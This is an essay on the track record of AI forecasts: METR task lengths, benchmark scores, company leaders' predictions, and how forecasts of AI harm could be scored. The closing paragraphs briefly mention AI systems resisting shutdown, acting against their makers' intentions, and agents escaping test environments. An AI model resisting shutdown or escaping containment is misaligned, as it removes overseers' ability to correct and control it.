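In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. The deadline was 15 years away, but this happened within about a year. The forecast's Brier score is a respectable 0.16, but a forecaster who also gave 60% and expected the event around 2038 would have got the same score, so a forecast can score well on a question with a distant deadline despite a large error about timing.

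METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic, which passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two.

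Superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses. Over nine months, they raised their expectations of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030 and the public in 2037. The experts' advantage over superforecasters in AI forecasts made up to 2025 may therefore not hold for newer ones.

Some people have forecast AI well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills and has the most direct bearing on harm of the tests listed. The forecast there was 20 points too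 low.

### Todd's comparison

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
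|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly rate of revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
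| AI solving a problem of Millennium difficulty | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, made some poor forecasts. For example, he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. He did better on METR's measure, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set them halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. Someone who sees the first rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months will predict 12%.

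His ranking deserves some weight, but less than the number of examples suggests, because most of them depend on the faster trend having continued. If progress had slowed to its earlier pace, the superforecasters would probably have come out ahead on almost every row. Eighteen months of AI progress is therefore closer to one test than to a dozen. Alexander also mentions that some forecasting specialists do not think there is a problem to explain.

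However, AI does look like an exception to the usual accuracy of forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which forecasting platforms were generally well calibrated, though biased in some important areas. Alexander says AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions but still underestimate AI.

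### How far to trust company leaders

Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives them a much worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as missed, three of them from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei, for example, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

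The tally covers only a handful of the most prominent claims and scores each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true. The AI researchers who expected a Millennium-level result in 2054 were off by 28 years. Someone planning for the effects of AI would have done better to add a year to the leaders' dates than to use the researchers' dates.

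But AI company leaders see unreleased models, and they decide how much to spend, what to build and when to release it. A chief executive who predicts that AI will do most of the company's programming can order the staff to use it. Optimistic forecasts also help companies raise money, which pays for the progress they forecast. These predictions can still be right, and a good record of predicting progress is useful for judging what comes next. It is much weaker evidence of how well a leader judges harm, because a company cannot decide what criminals will do with its product and has an interest in believing that its safeguards work.

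### From capability to harm

A record of predicting AI test scores does not help to choose between forecasts of an AI disaster, because a disaster requires more than capability. Someone must also misuse the AI, or it must act in ways its makers did not intend, and the safeguards must fail. Two people can agree that AI will be able to design a dangerous virus by 2030, while one puts the chance of the remaining steps at 20% and the other at one in 10,000.

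The institute sorted the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their views on dangers up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others. With only 38 questions, few of them about harm, the check could have missed a modest link.

Forecasters think faster AI progress brings more risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds these views and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and slow progress 80% likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the results of 2026 persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, their estimate rises to 6.8%. People who underestimated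 how fast AI capabilities would improve should therefore worry somewhat more than they did.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. Changing one's mind about how fast AI is advancing moves the estimate by a factor of about two, much less than the gap between the two groups.

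Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon either. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and a decade without it would be weak evidence. A 20% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3% a year, so the concerned group would be 97% confident that humanity will survive the next ten years, and the sceptics would be almost certain of it. Someone who began with no preference between the two views would favour the sceptics by 51 to 49 after those ten years. The evidence would be even weaker if the concerned group expects the danger only from later, more capable systems.

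Forecasters have also been right about some aspects of AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, studied an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that people had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated its growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, its economic effects. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little change in GDP and employment by now. They were about right on how slowly the economy would respond, even though they were badly wrong about what AI could do. Harm depends on that response as well as on the technology, so forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI's progress in mathematics may not be underestimating the pace of harm by the same margin.

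### Scoring smaller harms

Forecasts of harms that are serious but frequent enough to count would be a better test of judgment about harm, and the expert panel has begun to collect some. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. This reverses the usual gap, in which the public is more concerned than experts. Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

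Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked sooner. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. These totals include frauds in which AI played no part, so a forecast could prove correct because of changes in fraud unrelated to AI.

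A technicality can decide whether a forecast counts as right. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would call that a restriction, but it did not count because the models had already been released. Some questions have no neutral source to settle the answer, so the panel has tried asking what its own members will later say. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread one such question as asking what would happen rather than what the panel would later say. The institute changed the wording in its report but said its main findings stood.

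Telling good forecasters from bad ones takes many questions. Suppose one group gives a 30% chance to each of 20 separate incidents, another gives 10%, and the true chance is 30%. The first group will get the better score only about 76% of the time, compared with about 98% if there are 100 incidents. Break-ins by AI systems, injuries from wrong medical advice and large frauds with faked voices are, or may soon be, common enough to supply that many questions. Forecasters would also get the regular feedback that people need to learn from experience.

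Such a record could be used to correct forecasts as well as to rank forecasters. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already does something like this. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives its experts' forecasts alongside versions adjusted for pessimism. If incidents that AI experts had called 40% likely happened 25% of the time, a reader could treat their next 40% forecast as 25%.

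Two difficulties would remain. First, a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a forecast of a 60% chance of an attack on a power grid leads the operator to repair the weakness, the forecaster gets a bad score for a useful forecast. Second, a forecaster's record on incidents indicates how well they forecast catastrophes only if both have the same causes. Faked voices and faulty medical advice may reveal little about a system that resists shutdown. AI agents getting out of a test environment are more similar to that, so those incidents are the most worth forecasting.
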